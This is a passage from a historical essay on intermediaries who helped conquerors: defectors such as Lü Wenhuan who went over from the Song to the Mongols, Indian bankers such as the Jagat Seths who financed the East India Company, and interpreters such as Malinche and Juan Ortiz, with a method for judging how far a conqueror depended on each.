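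The besiegers used two forts downstream as well as boats to close the river. Khubilai sent Shi Tianze, by then a trusted adviser, to inspect the siege. Shi recommended a rampart between the forts and authorized another 20,000 troops. Xia Gui's relief fleet failed and lost fifty junks. Another general, Fan Wenhu, lost 2,000 men and thirty boats in October 1270. In September 1272 a force of 3,000 men got through, but when the survivors tried to sail out, the Mongols were waiting, with straw burning along the banks to light the river. According to HistoryNet, a Song defector had warned the Mongols.

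The Song also made mistakes that no defector had caused. Lü Wende died in the winter of 1269–70, and his successor, Li Tingzhi, had no ties to the Lü family. Fan Wenhu, Lü Wende's son-in-law, did not want to serve under Li. As Fang tells it, Fan wrote to Jia Sidao, the chief minister, promising to beat the Mongols in a single battle and give Jia all the credit, provided he did not have to take Li's orders. Jia agreed. For the rest of the siege, the relief forces had two separate commands.

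### Lü Wenhuan's surrender

Lü Wenhuan defended Xiangyang for about five years. In 1269 the Mongol generals wrote to him, exaggerating the size of their army and promising him high rank and good pay if he surrendered. They also warned him that the Song court might begin to doubt his family's loyalty because the family had become so powerful. Lü rejected the offer, and in March 1270 he tried to break out with 10,000 men. In 1271 Khubilai issued an edict inviting him to submit, and Lü rejected that too.

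Late in 1272 the Mongols attacked Fancheng with new siege engines built by Isma'il of Hilla and Ala al-Din of Mosul, two engineers whom Khubilai's nephew had sent from Persia. The machines were the first counterweight trebuchets in China, and they outranged anything inside the walls. Hanson gives them most of the credit for the city's fall. HistoryNet credits the fleet, which beat off the Song ships while the army destroyed the pontoon bridge to Xiangyang. Both probably helped, since the bridge had allowed Xiangyang to send reinforcements. When Fancheng fell, early in 1273, the Mongols killed its soldiers and civilians and piled up the bodies to frighten the garrison at Xiangyang.

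After taking Fancheng, the Mongols could probably have stormed Xiangyang. Instead they waited for Lü Wenhuan to give in, because they wanted to avoid heavy losses and knew how important his family was. They even recalled Liu Zheng from the front so that his hatred of the Lüs would not spoil the negotiations. Lü surrendered about a month after Fancheng fell, and Khubilai made him a high-ranking general.

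Lü then drew up a plan for conquering the rest of the Song. He knew the Yangtze valley and where the Song had placed their troops, so he could guide the Mongols around the strongest towns. This saved them from repeating the siege of Xiangyang at every fortress on the way to the capital.

### Why one surrender led to others

Song emperors usually distrusted generals and tried to stop them building a personal following. Fang asks how the Lü family still came to control so much of the frontier. One reason is that the Song had never found a good way to train commanders. Their written military examination mostly attracted scholars who hoped to move into civil office. Practical skill in war passed from father to son, so the court needed military families even though it feared them.

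Lü Wende sold firewood and hunted for a living before he joined the army, and he rose because he won battles and was careful to flatter civil officials. He was especially useful to Jia Sidao. By custom no general could become chief minister, so Jia could let Lü win victories without creating a rival for his own job. In return Jia gave him nearly everything he asked for, including posts for his relatives and followers. People called the troops in the middle Yangtze region "the family army of the Lü clan".

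The table lists the main members of the network, all of whom Fang traces to the Mongol side.

| Commander | Tie to Lü Wende | Position under the Song |
|---|---|---|
| Lü Wenhuan | Younger brother | Commander at Xiangyang |
| Lü Wenfu | First cousin | Governor of a circuit (a large district) in the Huai region |
| Lü Shikui | Son | Prefect on the frontier |
| Fan Wenhu | Son-in-law | Deputy commander in the Palace Guard |
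| Xia Gui | Former subordinate | Military commissioner of Sichuan, later of Huainan |

After Xiangyang fell, Lü Wenfu and Lü Shikui asked to retire, and other officials called for Fan Wenhu's punishment. The emperor and Jia Sidao kept the family in place because they feared that replacing so many commanders at once would spread panic, and believed that men who owed the court so much would stay loyal. In the autumn of 1274 the Mongols marched south with Lü Wenhuan in the vanguard, and he called on his old colleagues to surrender. His relatives and former subordinates quickly surrendered and helped persuade other commanders to do the same.

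Fang explains this by self-interest. The Lüs had fought the Mongols for years and knew how strong they were. Lü Wenhuan's relatives could see from his new rank that Khubilai kept his promises. They might not have believed this from a stranger. Because the court had entrusted so much of the river to one group, no other army was in a position to stop them.

The court went on trusting the family after 1273, so suspicion brought on by one man's surrender can't have been the main thing that forced the rest to follow, though the warning in the letter of 1269 might suggest this explanation. Suspicion may still have worried Lü Wenfu and Lü Shikui, who had tried to resign.

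It is harder to tell how much Lü Wenhuan's persuasion added to the threat of the Mongol army, because officials with no known tie to his family were also giving up. Chu quotes an edict in which the empress dowager complained that officials in the capital were leaving their posts and those in the provinces were abandoning their cities. Li Tingzhi, an experienced commander outside the network, did not defect, and later writers counted him among the martyrs of the dynasty. His case fits Fang's explanation, but a single case is weak evidence. The family network probably made the collapse along the Yangtze much faster, though a badly frightened government might have lost the war even without these family ties.

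The Song court then tried to use the same connections to seek peace. In late 1275 it wrote to Lü Wenhuan, blaming the war on Jia Sidao and asking Lü to arrange a truce. It also promoted Lü Shimeng, the last of the family still on its side, and sent him to negotiate. Neither man obtained any concession. The Mongols had already broken the Song defences, and Lü Wenhuan had little leverage over a ruler who no longer needed his help. The court surrendered unconditionally early in 1276.

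### Liu Mengyan's failure to persuade

Liu Mengyan, a civil official, was much less successful than Lü Wenhuan at winning over his former colleagues. He had come first in the civil service examination of 1244 and became chief minister of the Song in 1275. When the Mongols approached the capital that winter, he fled to his home town, Quzhou, and surrendered when they took it in 1276. For about a year the Mongols gave him nothing to do. He begged a former colleague to recommend him, and by the end of 1278 he was minister of personnel. The Mongols probably hoped that other educated southerners would follow such a famous man.

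Chu counts seven holders of the highest examination degree whom Liu recommended to Khubilai, and only one of them took office. Liu also tried to recruit Wen Tianxiang, another former chief minister, who had led the resistance after the capital fell, but Wen spat on him. Even after years of service, defectors could not be sure that the Mongols trusted them. When other former Song officials later discussed asking Khubilai to release Wen, Liu objected that Wen might raise another army and that they would all be blamed.

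Lü Wenhuan's colleagues were commanders who faced approaching armies and had cities and troops to trade for good terms. The scholars whom Liu approached in the 1280s could safely stay at home, and several did, as teachers or recluses. They were also more likely to care about a strict rule, widespread among educated men since the eleventh century, that anyone who had served one dynasty must not serve the next.

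The historian Chen Dezhi, whose figures Chu reports, traced 328 men who had earned the highest degree in the last decades of the Song. Of these, 71 died for the dynasty, 174 withdrew from public life and 83 joined the Yuan. The sample probably overstates the scholars' loyalty. Jay Preston, in a study of the Song loyalists, points out that the traditional compilers of their biographies admired them and wanted to add names that earlier collections had missed.

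Liu's examination class, that of 1244, had the largest share of men who joined the Yuan, at 45.5%. Chu suggests that Liu's example may have influenced them, but admits that this is not proved. Chen compared 17 classes averaging about 19 men each, so one class could easily stand out by chance.

### Who counts as a defector?

Zhang Hongfan commanded the Mongol fleet that destroyed the last Song forces at sea in 1279. He had never served the Song, though some later books call him a traitor to it. He was born in 1238 in Hebei, which the Mongols already held, and the Song had lost north China more than a century before. His father, Zhang Rou, had changed sides, so a generation later the Mongols had a Chinese admiral they did not need to win over. The Song commander in the same battle, Zhang Shijie, is much better described as a defector. He had served under Zhang Rou and fled to the Song to escape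 punishment for a crime.

Yelü Chucai is a less obvious case. He was a Khitan, descended from the Liao royal house, and worked as an official for the Jin until the Mongols captured their capital, on the site of modern Beijing, in 1215. He then entered Chinggis Khan's service, and under Ögedei he organized the taxation of north China. Although he was not Chinese, he counts as a defector because he had served the Jin, which lasted until 1234. His ancestry may have made the change easier, since the Jurchens, who founded the Jin, had overthrown the Liao. An army of horsemen needed his administrative skill at least as much as it needed ships.

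Isma'il and Ala al-Din, the engineers at Fancheng, came because one Mongol ruler asked another for experts. They did not belong to Chinese society, and were neither defectors nor intermediaries. The Mongol empire was large enough to import a technical skill from Iraq, but it could not have found anyone there with influence over Lü Wenfu.

Liu Mengyan is a borderline case of a defector. He went over to the Mongols about three months after the Song court surrendered, so the government he had served no longer existed. But some loyalists were still fighting for two young princes, and they would have said he still had a side to be loyal to. Either way, he was an intermediary, because the Mongols used his reputation to recruit others.

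### Motives

Fang writes that self-interest was "certainly" the main reason for the Lü family's surrender. That is plausible for the relatives who gave in quickly in 1274 and 1275, but less convincing for Lü Wenhuan himself, unless self-interest includes staying alive. He turned down rank and money in 1269, and another invitation in 1271. By 1273 Fancheng had fallen, no help was coming and he had seen what the Mongols did to a city that fought to the end. A reward may have made it easier to surrender, but it had not persuaded him while he still had a chance of holding out. He may also have wanted to save the people inside the walls, though no source confirms this.

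Liu Zheng defected mainly because he feared his own side, and his feeling that it had never given him proper credit made that fear worse. Neither motive depended on an offer from the Mongols. The Song could have kept him by giving him a fair hearing, which would have taken far fewer resources than the siege that followed.

Wang Shixian, a Jin general who went over to the Mongols in the 1230s, is the clearest example of a man who changed sides for gain. In the *Yuan History* he is a loyal officer who gives in only after the Jin have fallen, to spare the people of his town. Chu compares this with the history of the Jin dynasty, where Wang is a rebel who presents the Mongols with a city he has just taken from the Jin. The eighteenth-century historian Qian Daxin traced the flattering version to the Wang family's own records, which a Yuan scholar had trusted and the compilers of the *Yuan History*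 had then copied. Qian's explanation is good, and it is a reason to be careful with other noble motives in the official biographies, because defectors who did well founded important families whose descendants could afford to have the defectors' lives written up.

### How later writers judged them

Chinese writers had not always condemned officials who changed masters. Feng Dao, a tenth-century minister, served twelve emperors from four families. The historians who wrote about him soon afterwards, some of whom had changed sides themselves, did not criticize him for it. In the eleventh century Ouyang Xiu and Sima Guang, two leading Song historians, held him up as an example of disloyalty. Their stricter view was well established by the time the Mongols arrived, and scholars judged Liu Mengyan by it.

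The worst charges against Liu came about two hundred years after his surrender. His contemporaries mocked him for serving the Yuan but did not accuse him of selling Song territory. A court history of 1476 still recorded that Quzhou had put up a strong defence before he surrendered. Then Zhou Li, a scholar who submitted a commentary on that history in 1498, left out the defence and wrote that Liu had shamelessly gone out to greet the enemy. Another writer of the period, He Qiaoxin, accused him of giving up the city in haste. Chu finds no new evidence behind these changes and connects them with stronger feeling against "barbarian" rule and with the growing fame of Wen Tianxiang. Wen's career had been so similar to Liu's that praising Wen became a way of condemning Liu.

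Writers also disagreed about how much service counted as betrayal. Jay Preston found the same men listed as loyalists in one book and collaborators in another, often because they had taken a teaching post late in life. Scholars under the Ming dynasty, which drove out the Mongols in 1368, tended to condemn any job under the Yuan. Quan Zuwang, who lived under the Qing dynasty that followed, thought a loyalist could run a local academy without disgrace but not serve as an instructor for a whole prefecture.

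Khubilai had little respect for Liu Mengyan. He once had Zhao Mengfu, a member of the fallen Song imperial family, write a poem making fun of him. Zhao wrote that Liu had accepted the favours of the Song and never dared to speak against its wicked ministers, so he had better save his loyalty for the Yuan. Generals who surrendered, such as Fan Wenhu and Lü Wenhuan, received higher offices and had more influence than the scholars who did.

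## Financiers: Indian bankers and the East India Company

Lü Wenhuan's relatives and old comrades brought the Mongols cities and troops. A banker could help a conqueror from home by getting pay to his soldiers. Soldiers wanted their pay every month, wherever they were, and were likely to desert or mutiny without it. In eighteenth-century India, getting silver to an army on time required specialists, most of whom were Indian.

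In Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, the historian William Dalrymple argues that financiers across India chose to back the East India Company, and that this choice did more than anything else to establish British rule. He points to the banking family that helped overthrow the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and to the financiers who routinely lent to the Company and moved its money during later wars.

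### Coins, taxes and hundis

Much of India's silver came from South America through trade, and merchants had to turn it into rupees before they could spend it. At Surat, the Mughal empire's main port, the queues at the mint grew so long in the busy season that merchants went to licensed private bankers instead, according to CAPASIA's *Understanding “Aunth” (આન્ટ) in the 18th century*. Rupees from different mints and years varied in value, so money-changers, or *shroffs*, tested the coins and charged for exchanging one kind for another.

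Landholders owed their taxes in silver on fixed dates, often before they had sold their crops. A banker could advance the money and collect it later with interest. The government then had to move its revenue to the capital. In the early eighteenth century the roads became too dangerous to keep sending Bengal's tribute to Delhi as bullion under armed guard, so the province's governor, Murshid Quli Khan, sent it through a banking family's credit network instead.

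The usual instrument for this was the *hundi*, a written order to pay a sum of money at another place or date. Subramanian (1987), in *Banias and the British*, cites a letter of November 1767 in which the Company's government in Bengal told Bombay that it intended to send 5 lakh rupees. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.) With an invented charge of 2%, a transfer of that size could work like this:

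1. The Company's treasury in Calcutta pays 5 lakh rupees in silver to a banking house that has a partner in Surat.
2. The house writes a hundi ordering its partner to pay 4.9 lakh a fixed number of days after he sees the paper.
3. A courier carries the hundi west, and a second courier can take a copy by another road.
4. The partner pays the Company's agent from silver he already has in Surat, and the agent sends it to the army.
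5. The Calcutta house now owes its partner money. He gets it back by selling hundis payable in Bengal to Gujarati merchants who want to buy silk there.

No silver crosses India in this transfer. Five lakh rupees weighed nearly six tonnes, enough to load about fifty bullocks, and the Marathas controlled much of the country between Calcutta and the west. If a soldier earned eight rupees a month, the 4.9 lakh would pay 10,000 men for about six months. Without the bankers, the Company's army in the west could have mutinied over unpaid wages even while the Company had plenty of money in Calcutta.

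The last step matters because the Surat partner would eventually run out of silver if nobody wanted to send money the other way. He also depended on smaller lenders. In 1795 the Surat agent of Manohardas Dwarkadas, a banker from Benares, told the Company that his cash came from the deposits of the city's small and middling shroffs.

### Could bankers bring down an empire?

In *The ‘Great Firm’ Theory of the Decline of the Mughal Empire* (1979), Karen Leonard argued that bankers helped to destroy the empire. She called the big banking firms "indispensable allies" of the state, because its nobles and officials depended on them for money. Between 1650 and 1750, on her account, the firms moved their support to regional rulers and the East India Company, and the empire went bankrupt and fell apart.

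J. F. Richards objected in *Mughal State Finance and the Premodern World Economy* (1981) that the Mughal state had sound finances of its own, that its nobles got their money from official mints, and that its rulers controlled the bankers. Leonard replied that Richards had relied on flattering court chronicles, underestimated private credit, and not explained why such a well-financed empire collapsed.

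Neither Leonard nor Richards could point to a firm that had served both the Mughals and the states that replaced them. *Bankrolling Empire* (Sheth, 2023) follows one, the Jhaveri family of Ahmedabad in Gujarat, through four generations. The seventeenth-century emperors did not normally need the family's money, though princes fighting over the throne sometimes took it. By the early eighteenth century, long wars in the south had drained the treasury, and provincial governors and their rivals all wanted loans. Sheth therefore sides with Richards on the empire at its height and with Leonard on its successors. One family in one province cannot settle the question for all of India, but the sequence in Gujarat fits poorly with Leonard's theory, because the government ran short of money before it came to depend on bankers.

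Khushalchand Jhaveri found out in 1726 how dangerous such a government could be. He had already lent several lakh rupees to Sarbuland Khan, the governor of Gujarat, and was reluctant to lend more. The governor whipped him in front of the city's leading merchants and sent men to dig up his house for silver and jewels. Three days later he whipped him again and took another 2 lakh.

A governor with soldiers could always use force, so a banker had limited power to refuse a loan. But force could only get the governor the silver that Khushalchand already had. It could not make other merchants deposit money with Khushalchand, or persuade a partner in another city to pay his hundis. A ruler who needed credit year after year had to leave his bankers some reason to trust him.

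### The Jagat Seths

The family that moved Murshid Quli Khan's tribute were Jains from Marwar, in what is now Rajasthan. In 1722 the Mughal emperor gave them the hereditary title Jagat Seth, "banker of the world". According to the magazine Marwar, which covers their community, the house at its height collected two-thirds of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa for the nawab, minted coins, lent to landholders, financed trade and controlled exchange rates. The Seths could therefore earn from the same rupee several times as it went from a landholder to the nawab and then to Delhi.

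Between 1718 and 1730 the East India Company borrowed an average of 4 lakh rupees a year from them. The Daily Star's *Banking on the page of history* puts the interest on the house's loans at 40–50%. Some rural borrowers may have paid that much, but it is very unlikely that the Company did. It bought cloth in Bengal and had to wait many months for it to reach London and sell, so interest at that rate would have taken much of the profit.

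*Calcutta and J.Z. Holwell, a man on the periphery* (Branch, 2016) says that the Company's business in Bengal would have stopped without the Seths' loans. That is plausible for its trade in textiles, saltpetre and opium, since London could not always supply enough cash. But needing loans for trade does not necessarily mean that the Company also needed them to win battles.

The Seths were also experienced in politics. They had helped Alivardi Khan become nawab, and when he quarrelled with the Company they mediated for a fee. But his grandson Siraj-ud-Daulah, who succeeded him in 1756, demanded 30 million rupees from them, and when Mahtab Rai, the head of the family, said this was impossible, Siraj struck him. In Dalrymple's account, the money was for a war against Siraj's cousin. The Week, which draws on Sudeep Chakravarti's book about Plassey, says Mahtab Rai had failed to raise it from the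 Company and other merchants.

The historian Ghulam Husain Khan adds that Siraj often mocked the banker and sometimes threatened to have him circumcised. The National Army Museum stresses a more practical motive, that Mahtab Rai expected Siraj to seize his family's fortune. That fear was reasonable after what had happened in Ahmedabad.

### The plot and the false treaty

Clive captured Chandernagore, the main French settlement in Bengal, in March 1757. According to Dalrymple, he was preparing to take his troops back to Madras when envoys from the Seths invited him to join a coup. The Seths first supported a general named Yar Latif Khan, then persuaded Clive to back Mir Jafar, whom Siraj had demoted. They also posted an agent at court to watch Siraj.

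Omichund, a rich Calcutta merchant, carried messages between the plotters and William Watts, the Company's representative at the nawab's court in Murshidabad. He had dealt with the Company for years, but he had reason to resent it, because the British had imprisoned him in 1756 on suspicion of helping Siraj. Once he knew enough to ruin the plot, he demanded a share of Siraj's treasure in return for his silence. Some accounts put his demand at 30 lakh rupees.

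Clive had two versions of the treaty with Mir Jafar drawn up, a real one on white paper that gave Omichund nothing and a false one on red paper that included his reward. Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the British ships, refused to sign the false version, so one of Clive's associates forged Watson's signature. Clive later told Parliament that he would do the same again a hundred times. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, wrote that Clive had won "by promoting treason and forgery".

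Omichund had leverage only while Siraj could still punish the conspirators. After the battle he had nothing left to reveal, and no court would enforce a secret bargain. At a meeting in the Seths' house a few days later, a Company official told him that the red treaty was a trick. Robert Orme, an early historian of the Company, wrote that the shock drove Omichund mad. That seems exaggerated, since Clive told the directors about six weeks later that Omichund could still be useful.

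Mir Jafar's refusal to fight probably decided the battle. UCLA's history, which treats the result as settled in advance, goes too far in claiming that most of the nawab's soldiers had taken bribes to give up or change sides. According to the National Army Museum, a rainstorm put the nawab's guns out of action, and his men advanced because they assumed the British guns were wet too, but Clive's gunners had covered theirs with tarpaulins. The nawab's army suffered more than 500 casualties, and the British had 22 dead.

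In the real treaty, Mir Jafar promised 1.77 crore rupees in compensation for Siraj's capture of Calcutta the year before: 1 crore to the Company, 50 lakh to the city's British residents, 20 lakh to its Indian residents and 7 lakh to its Armenians. He also promised large gifts to the army, the navy and leading officials. Clive personally received about £234,000. But the treasury at Murshidabad held much less than the British had expected. At the meeting in the Seths' house, the two sides agreed that Mir Jafar would pay half at once and the rest over three years. He soon fell behind and had to assign the Company the revenue of some districts.

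The Seths' own contribution is less clear. Dalrymple says they raised the money to bribe Clive. The *Siyar-ul-Mutakherin*, Ghulam Husain Khan's history, claims they offered the British 3 crore rupees for the campaign. The figure is probably too high, as The Week suspects. At the rate it borrowed from the house in 1718–30, the Company would have taken 75 years to borrow that much. Three crore is also the sum Siraj had demanded from Mahtab Rai, so somebody may have confused the two stories.

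The payments promised in the treaty came from Mir Jafar and the treasury he took over. The Seths may well have paid something too, but they contributed most clearly as political brokers. They knew which generals hated Siraj and could approach them safely, and their support made it easier for the plotters to believe one another's promises. Another rich lender could have replaced their money more easily than their standing at court.

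### Who led the conspiracy?

Jean Law, the head of the French trading post at Murshidabad and an ally of Siraj, called the Seth bankers the originators of the Plassey revolution and wrote that the British could never have carried it out without them. Modern historians such as P. J. Marshall and Rajat Kanta Ray also stress the crisis inside Bengal. In a few months Siraj had alienated bankers, generals and courtiers, who saw the British as a useful force for a palace coup.

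Sushil Chaudhury disagrees, arguing in *The Prelude to Empire* (2000) that the British took the lead and drew the discontented courtiers in. He denies that Bengal was in any general crisis before 1757 and attributes the conquest to the private business of the Company's employees. These employees had tiny salaries (£5 a year for a writer, the lowest grade, and £40 for a senior merchant, according to Branch, citing Marshall) and lived on private trade. Chaudhury argues that this trade was losing ground to French and Armenian competitors, and that political control of Bengal would rescue it.

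The Company's council in Madras wrote instructions for Clive's expedition in October 1756 that support Chaudhury. The council advised an alliance with any party in Bengal that was dissatisfied with the nawab or had a claim to his throne, so the British were thinking about a change of ruler several months before the Seths approached Clive. The National Army Museum also says the Company made the decision to replace Siraj, after learning that he was negotiating with the French.

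Law's testimony is weaker than it looks. He knew the court well, but the French had just lost Chandernagore and he had failed to keep Siraj in power, so an all-powerful banking family made a convenient excuse. But Clive's instructions from Madras were to look for malcontents, and they named none. He still needed a general who would betray Siraj, and he could not choose one without help from Murshidabad. Chaudhury is persuasive about British motives, but he understates the importance of the people who turned a general ambition into a workable plot.

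### The Seths after Plassey

The Seths "thought the British would go away," Subramanian told The Week. The Marathas had raided Bengal and then left, and the Seths apparently expected the Company to do the same. But in 1760 the British replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. When Mir Qasim went to war with the British in 1763, he suspected the Seths of favouring them and had Mahtab Rai and his cousin Swaroop Chand killed.

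The house survived them but never recovered its position. The Company, which had controlled Bengal's revenue since 1765, moved the treasury from Murshidabad to Calcutta in 1772. In 1782 it announced that the Benares house of Gopaldas would replace the Jagat Seths as the government's banker.

Kumkum Chatterjee finds that merchants and bankers in Bengal and Bihar both collaborated and clashed with the Company in the early years of its rule. Bankers went on lending to the new rulers and moving their money, but lost much of their old influence over revenue, coinage and politics. The Gopaldas house did well, and Company support helped it expand into western India for the first time. Its success makes it hard to say that the Company simply ruined its bankers, though the rise of a new favourite in Benares did not help the Seths.

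### Surat and the wars in the west

The Company was much poorer in Bombay than in Calcutta. In 1761 its officials in Surat were borrowing sums of 6,000 to 9,500 rupees from small shroffs. Bombay's accountant-general later estimated that the government needed 56 lakh rupees, equivalent to nearly 600 loans of 9,500 rupees each. Money from Bengal covered part of the shortfall. In August 1769, for example, officials in Surat reported that they had received 7 lakh.

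Subramanian argues that the Banias, Hindu and Jain merchants and bankers from trading castes, made the Company's expansion in western India possible by lending it money and cashing its bills. Her book *Indigenous capital and imperial expansion* (1996) extends the argument to the defeat of the Marathas. According to the summary printed by Menrva Books, without the Banias the British would not have succeeded under Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, "at the time and in the manner" that they did. This wording leaves open whether they would have won later or by other means.

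Torri (1987), in *Surat During the Second Half of the Eighteenth Century*, attacks an earlier part of her argument, that an "Anglo-Bania order", an alliance between the Company and Bania merchants, dominated the city. He cites a 1752 list of Surat's principal merchants and shroffs, which names seven Muslims, two Armenians and only four Hindus. By the 1760s, he adds, the most influential merchants under British protection were Parsis. Banias were also not the only people who gave the Company credit. In 1795 a Parsi contractor, Bomonji Muncherji, agreed to use his own capital and credit if the Company could not pay him a first instalment of about 2 lakh rupees.

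The two historians also disagree about the British capture of Surat's castle in 1759. Torri gives much of the credit to a naval squadron that protected Bombay while the expedition was away, and thinks the merchants achieved nothing. Subramanian (1991), in *The Eighteenth-Century Social Order in Surat*, replies that he left out the part of a document recording that merchants sent two delegates to the British at the city gates to tell them that "the hearts of the trading interests" were with them. The passage helps her case, but merchants facing an army might have said this whatever they felt.

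Torri's list is evidence against an Anglo-Bania order in the 1750s. It is weaker evidence against the argument about credit, because leading merchants included shipowners and importers who did not necessarily have partners in Benares or Calcutta. Torri also accepts a visitor's description of Surat's Hindus as "the first and richest merchants" in the city in the late 1780s, well before the Company's decisive wars against the Marathas. Subramanian's case for the later period therefore holds up fairly well against Torri's criticism, provided it allows for Parsi and other lenders.

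The Company thought that the bankers had too much power. In 1795 the government in Calcutta told Bombay to find a way of reducing their influence over the exchange rate. In 1807 a senior Bombay official named Rickards proposed a bank with branches throughout India, which would transfer money without the bankers and free merchants from "the artifices of shroffs". These complaints suggest that officials had no easy alternative way to pay their troops.

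### Credit or revenue?

Dalrymple is right that the Company needed more than better weapons. Its Indian rivals had largely caught up by 1780, as they showed by beating Company armies at Talegaon in 1779 and Pollilur in 1780. After that, he argues, the advantage lay with whoever could raise and move the most money. He quotes Burton Stein's remark that the conquest of India was "as much bought as fought". The sums involved suggest that the bankers supplied only part of the money.

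| Sum | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Company's average yearly borrowing from the Jagat Seths, 1718–30 | 400,000 |
| Transfer from Bengal to Bombay announced in 1767 | 500,000 |
| Yearly revenue of the Maratha leader Scindia from Malwa, about 1800 | 1,200,000 |
| Compensation promised by Mir Jafar in 1757 | 17,700,000 |
| Company's yearly revenue surplus from Bengal, about 1800 | 25,000,000 |

The yearly surplus from Bengal was more than sixty times what the Company had once borrowed from the Seths in a year. It was about twenty times Scindia's income from Malwa, though this overstates the Company's advantage because Malwa was only his home territory. From 1765 the Company could use Indian taxes to buy Indian goods for export, which made it much less dependent on loans like those from the Seths.

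The Company kept borrowing even though it had tax revenue. Under Wellesley, its army grew from 115,000 to 155,000 men within a few years, and its debt in India more than tripled between 1798 and 1806. Even a very large surplus could not pay for all of his wars as they happened. Taxes also came in in particular seasons and mostly in Bengal, while the army needed cash every month in places hundreds of miles away.

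But bankers were willing to lend so much largely because of the revenue. Ray, whom Dalrymple quotes, attributes the Company's good credit to its reputation for paying its debts and its ability to offer the largest revenue surplus in India as security. Dalrymple's title therefore has the relationship partly backwards. An underwriter bears the loss if a venture fails, and after 1765 Bengal's taxpayers, more than the bankers, backed the Company's debts.

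The size of the surplus also weakened each banker's position, because such a good customer could choose among lenders. By Wellesley's time, banking houses were sending agents with the Company's armies to supply cash to the troops and their paymasters. Two Benares firms, Mannu Lal and Beniparshad, asked the Company to promise them preference when its army needed money.

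## How to tell whether a conqueror depended on an intermediary

Mannu Lal and Beniparshad would not have needed to ask the Company for preference if it had had nowhere else to borrow. The Company needed bankers to pay its troops, but it did not need these two firms. Writers on conquest often blur this difference. Díaz del Castillo, in *Personal Account, Bernal Díaz del Castillo*, claimed that without Malinche the Spaniards could not have understood the language of Mexico. He may have meant that she was very useful, that nobody else could have done her work, or that the expedition would have failed without somebody who could. Each of these claims needs its own test:

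- *The intermediary helped.* Take away what she did and leave everything else as it was. She helped if the outsider would then have got less, or got it later or at a higher price.
- *This person was indispensable.* Take her away, but let the outsider look for a replacement. The claim holds if nobody could have done the work in time at a bearable cost.
- *Someone in this role was indispensable.* Take away everyone who could do the work, and let the outsider try other methods, such as force or sign language. The claim holds if these would have failed or taken far too long.

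Suppose an army with a good interpreter takes a capital in two years. With no interpreter, it would have needed ten. If she had died at the start, the army would have needed four months to find and train another. Having an interpreter therefore saved the army eight years, but having her in particular saved it only four months. A historian who credits her with all eight years exaggerates her importance by a factor of 24. However, if the army had food for only three months, a four-month delay could have destroyed it, and she would have been indispensable.

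The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined dependence similarly. One party depends on another more when it wants something the other controls more strongly, and less when it can get that thing elsewhere more easily, taking into account what it would have to give up to do so. By this definition, an outsider's dependence varies with its ambitions, so a captain who wants to trade beads for gold needs an interpreter less than one who wants an empire.

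The answer can also differ for the conqueror and the government he served. The governor of Cuba had sent expeditions to the mainland in 1517 and 1518, before Cortés sailed. If Cortés had died on the coast because he had no interpreter, another captain would probably have followed within a few years. Cortés may therefore have needed Malinche to survive, even if the Spanish crown needed her only to win sooner.

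An intermediary can be indispensable without deserving most of the credit, because several people can be indispensable at once. In the spring of 1519, Aguilar and Malinche could interpret between Spanish and Nahuatl only by working together, so Cortés would have lost this service if he had lost either of them.

### Two voyages without Nahuatl

Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed from Cuba in February 1517 with just over a hundred men and no interpreter. At the tip of Yucatán, a Maya chief used signs to invite the Spaniards to his town, then led them into an ambush. During the fight the Spaniards captured Melchor and Julián, who later became interpreters. At Campeche, priests lit a pile of reeds and indicated by signs that the Spaniards must leave before it burned out. At Champotón, farther along the coast, the Maya killed more than fifty Spaniards in about half an hour. Córdoba died of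 his wounds soon after reaching Cuba.

An interpreter might have picked up a hint of the ambush, but the Spaniards understood what the burning reeds meant without one. They kept landing because their water casks leaked. The Maya had good reason to drive off armed strangers, and better translation might not have changed their minds.

Juan de Grijalva followed in 1518 with about 200 men, taking Julián and Melchor. He was already looking for a substitute for them. At Cozumel he had Julián ask some men in a canoe about two Spaniards lost on the earlier voyage. According to *Of the second discovery made by the Adelantado Diego Velazquez*, Grijalva wanted the Spaniards back partly because they would probably have learned some of the language. The men in the canoe said one was dead and the other alive.

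In Tabasco the interpreters were useful. The local people had gathered their warriors and were felling trees for barricades, but after Grijalva spoke to them through Julián and Melchor, they brought food and a little gold instead of attacking. The Spaniards also heard the word "Mexico" there several times without knowing what it meant. Farther west, people spoke Nahuatl, which Julián did not understand. One of Moctezuma's governors received the Spaniards there, and they bartered by signs for six days and obtained gold worth more than 1,500 pesos.

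Signs were enough for trade but not for finding out who Moctezuma's enemies were, which Cortés learned from the people of Cempoala a year later. This is fair evidence that Cortés needed a Nahuatl interpreter of some kind, though his voyage differed from Grijalva's in other ways. Cortés had more than twice as many men. By the time Grijalva considered founding a colony, his bread was mouldy and ten of his men had died of wounds, so he might well have gone home even with Malinche to interpret for him.

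The evidence that Cortés depended on Malinche in particular comes from the limits of another Nahuatl speaker, Francisco. Grijalva had taken him from the Nahuatl-speaking coast, and he was with Cortés in Tabasco in 1519. Díaz del Castillo recalls that Francisco did not know the Tabascans' language, so he could not work through Aguilar as Malinche did. After about nine months with the Spaniards, he still had to tell Cortés about the country ahead by signs. He eventually learned Spanish, but Cortés could hardly have kept 500 men waiting on the coast until then.

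Cortés might have found someone else who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. Xicallanco, where Malinche's captors sold her, was a trading port, and other people there probably knew both languages. He would still have had to find one of them and persuade or force them to help. Malinche probably saved him months rather than years, but in the summer of 1519 a delay of a few months could have decided whether the expedition survived.

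### De Soto after the death of Juan Ortiz

Hernando de Soto's expedition is a closer comparison, because the same army had a good interpreter and then lost him. De Soto landed in Florida in 1539 and spent three years marching through what is now the south-eastern United States. His interpreter was Juan Ortiz, a Spanish soldier. According to *The Discovery and Conquest of Terra Florida*, by a Gentleman of Elvas, Native people captured Ortiz in 1528 and he did not meet Spaniards again for eleven years.

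Ortiz died in the winter of 1541–42, in present-day Arkansas. His replacement was a young man whom the Spaniards had seized at Cutifachiqui, hundreds of miles to the east, and who had since learned some Spanish. The army now needed a day to learn what Ortiz could have explained in four words. The young man often understood the opposite of what they asked, so they would march in the wrong direction for one to three days before turning back.

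De Soto therefore had an immediate but very poor substitute. He could still conduct some diplomacy. That spring he sent word to the chief of Quigalta, across the Mississippi, that he was the child of the sun and expected a visit. The chief replied that he would believe de Soto was the sun's child if he dried up the river.

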